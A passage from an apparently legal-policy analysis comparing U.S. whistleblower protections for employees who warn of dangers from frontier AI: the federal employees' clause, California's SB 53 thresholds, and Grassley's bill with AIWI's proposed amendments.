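| Who may report a danger | Most civilian employees of federal agencies, and job applicants | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| To whom | No fixed list, but secrecy laws and some executive orders limit disclosure | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or act |
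| About what danger | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |

For federal employees, the clause appears in the U.S. Code title *Government Organization and Employees*, where Congress has had to decide how a warning differs from a disagreement about policy. In 2003, an employee named Chambers spoke to a Washington Post reporter about what she said was a danger to the public. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, treated the interview as a policy disagreement in a decision that the Federal Circuit later reviewed. The Board would protect such a disagreement only if the policy's legitimacy was "not debatable among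 reasonable people". Hardly any warning about frontier AI would pass such a test, because researchers disagree about so much.

Under the present statute, a communication about a lawful, discretionary policy decision ordinarily does not count as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of a violation of law or of a substantial and specific danger, among other things. Congress has therefore protected warnings about such dangers even when an official with legal authority has considered the matter and made a lawful decision. In that case, a public authority has actually accepted the danger, whereas legislative silence only allows acceptance to be inferred. Congress still did not treat the warning as a challenge to the official's authority to decide.

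Two features of the law keep the final judgment away from the individual employee. Her belief must be one that a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably hold, so sincere alarm is not enough. And if she reports to the Special Counsel, the federal official who handles such disclosures, the U.S. Code provides for forwarding the report, where appropriate, to the Attorney General or the head of an agency, so neither she nor the Special Counsel decides what to do about the danger.

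In SB 53, California's legislators made more of the judgment themselves by setting a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk: more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The evaluator's job in the running example probably qualifies them as a covered employee, but the expected damage is too small to meet the threshold.

LawAI objects that these numbers are hard to estimate when the risks are new, and that on this wording a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. Deaths from one model might also fall outside the definition if they happened at different times and in different ways. The threshold reduces juries' discretion, but it requires an employee to make an estimate that her company's own experts might be unable to make. LawAI adds that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress. If so, an employee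 who warned Congress could lose her protection under this section.

The Act also gives the company a chance to deal with the danger first, although an employee may go directly to the authorities. SB 53's whistleblower section requires large developers to accept anonymous internal reports, send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Two whistleblower lawyers complain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the Act does not expressly provide compensation for economic loss or emotional distress. LawAI believes that an employee who sued successfully would be entitled to damages, so a court may need to settle the question.

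Grassley's bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read the similar wording for federal employees as requiring a catastrophe. But Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms would not qualify. An evaluator with a worrying test result could therefore be protected, while a colleague who believed that AI research in general would end badly probably would not be.

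Under the bill, regulators, law enforcement and Congress decide how to respond to a report. An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Department of Labor, and may go to federal court only if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Either side can then ask for a jury. Because any member or committee of Congress may receive the report, an employee could use the bill to tell legislators about a danger they had never considered, and it would be strange to call that overriding them.

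### AIWI's criticisms of the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would take years of litigation to interpret. An employee would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial.

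They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" meets the definition. She would not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. But the phrase could leave the earliest internal warning unprotected. If she tells her supervisor about the test results on the day she first sees them, the company has not yet had time to respond, so it may not have failed to do anything.

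Removing the bill's reference to an inappropriate response would also answer part of the worry about juries. To decide whether an employee reasonably thought a response inappropriate, jurors must form some view of what the developer should have done, which brings them closer to setting safety standards. If the bill referred only to a danger, they could concentrate on the employee's evidence for that danger. People who want to keep policy out of the courtroom therefore have a reason to support AIWI's amendment.

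Gitau and colleagues also criticise whom and what the bill covers. Researchers at an outside organisation that tests a model under an unpaid partnership might be the first to discover that the developer had misrepresented the results, but the bill would not cover them because they are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. AIWI would protect anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The bill protects reports of illegal conduct only if the conduct violates federal law, so a report that a developer had breached SB 53 would have to qualify as a report of danger or depend on state protection.

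Their most far-reaching proposal is to protect an employee who goes public if official channels have failed, or if she reasonably believes that using them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or that the danger is imminent and serious. They overstate the proposal's novelty when they call protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States, because the federal employees' clause protects "any disclosure" that meets its conditions and does not require the recipient to be an official. Extending similar protection to employees of private AI companies would still be a considerable change, since the employee would decide when officials had failed and the public needed to know. Congress could reject that proposal and still protect confidential reports.
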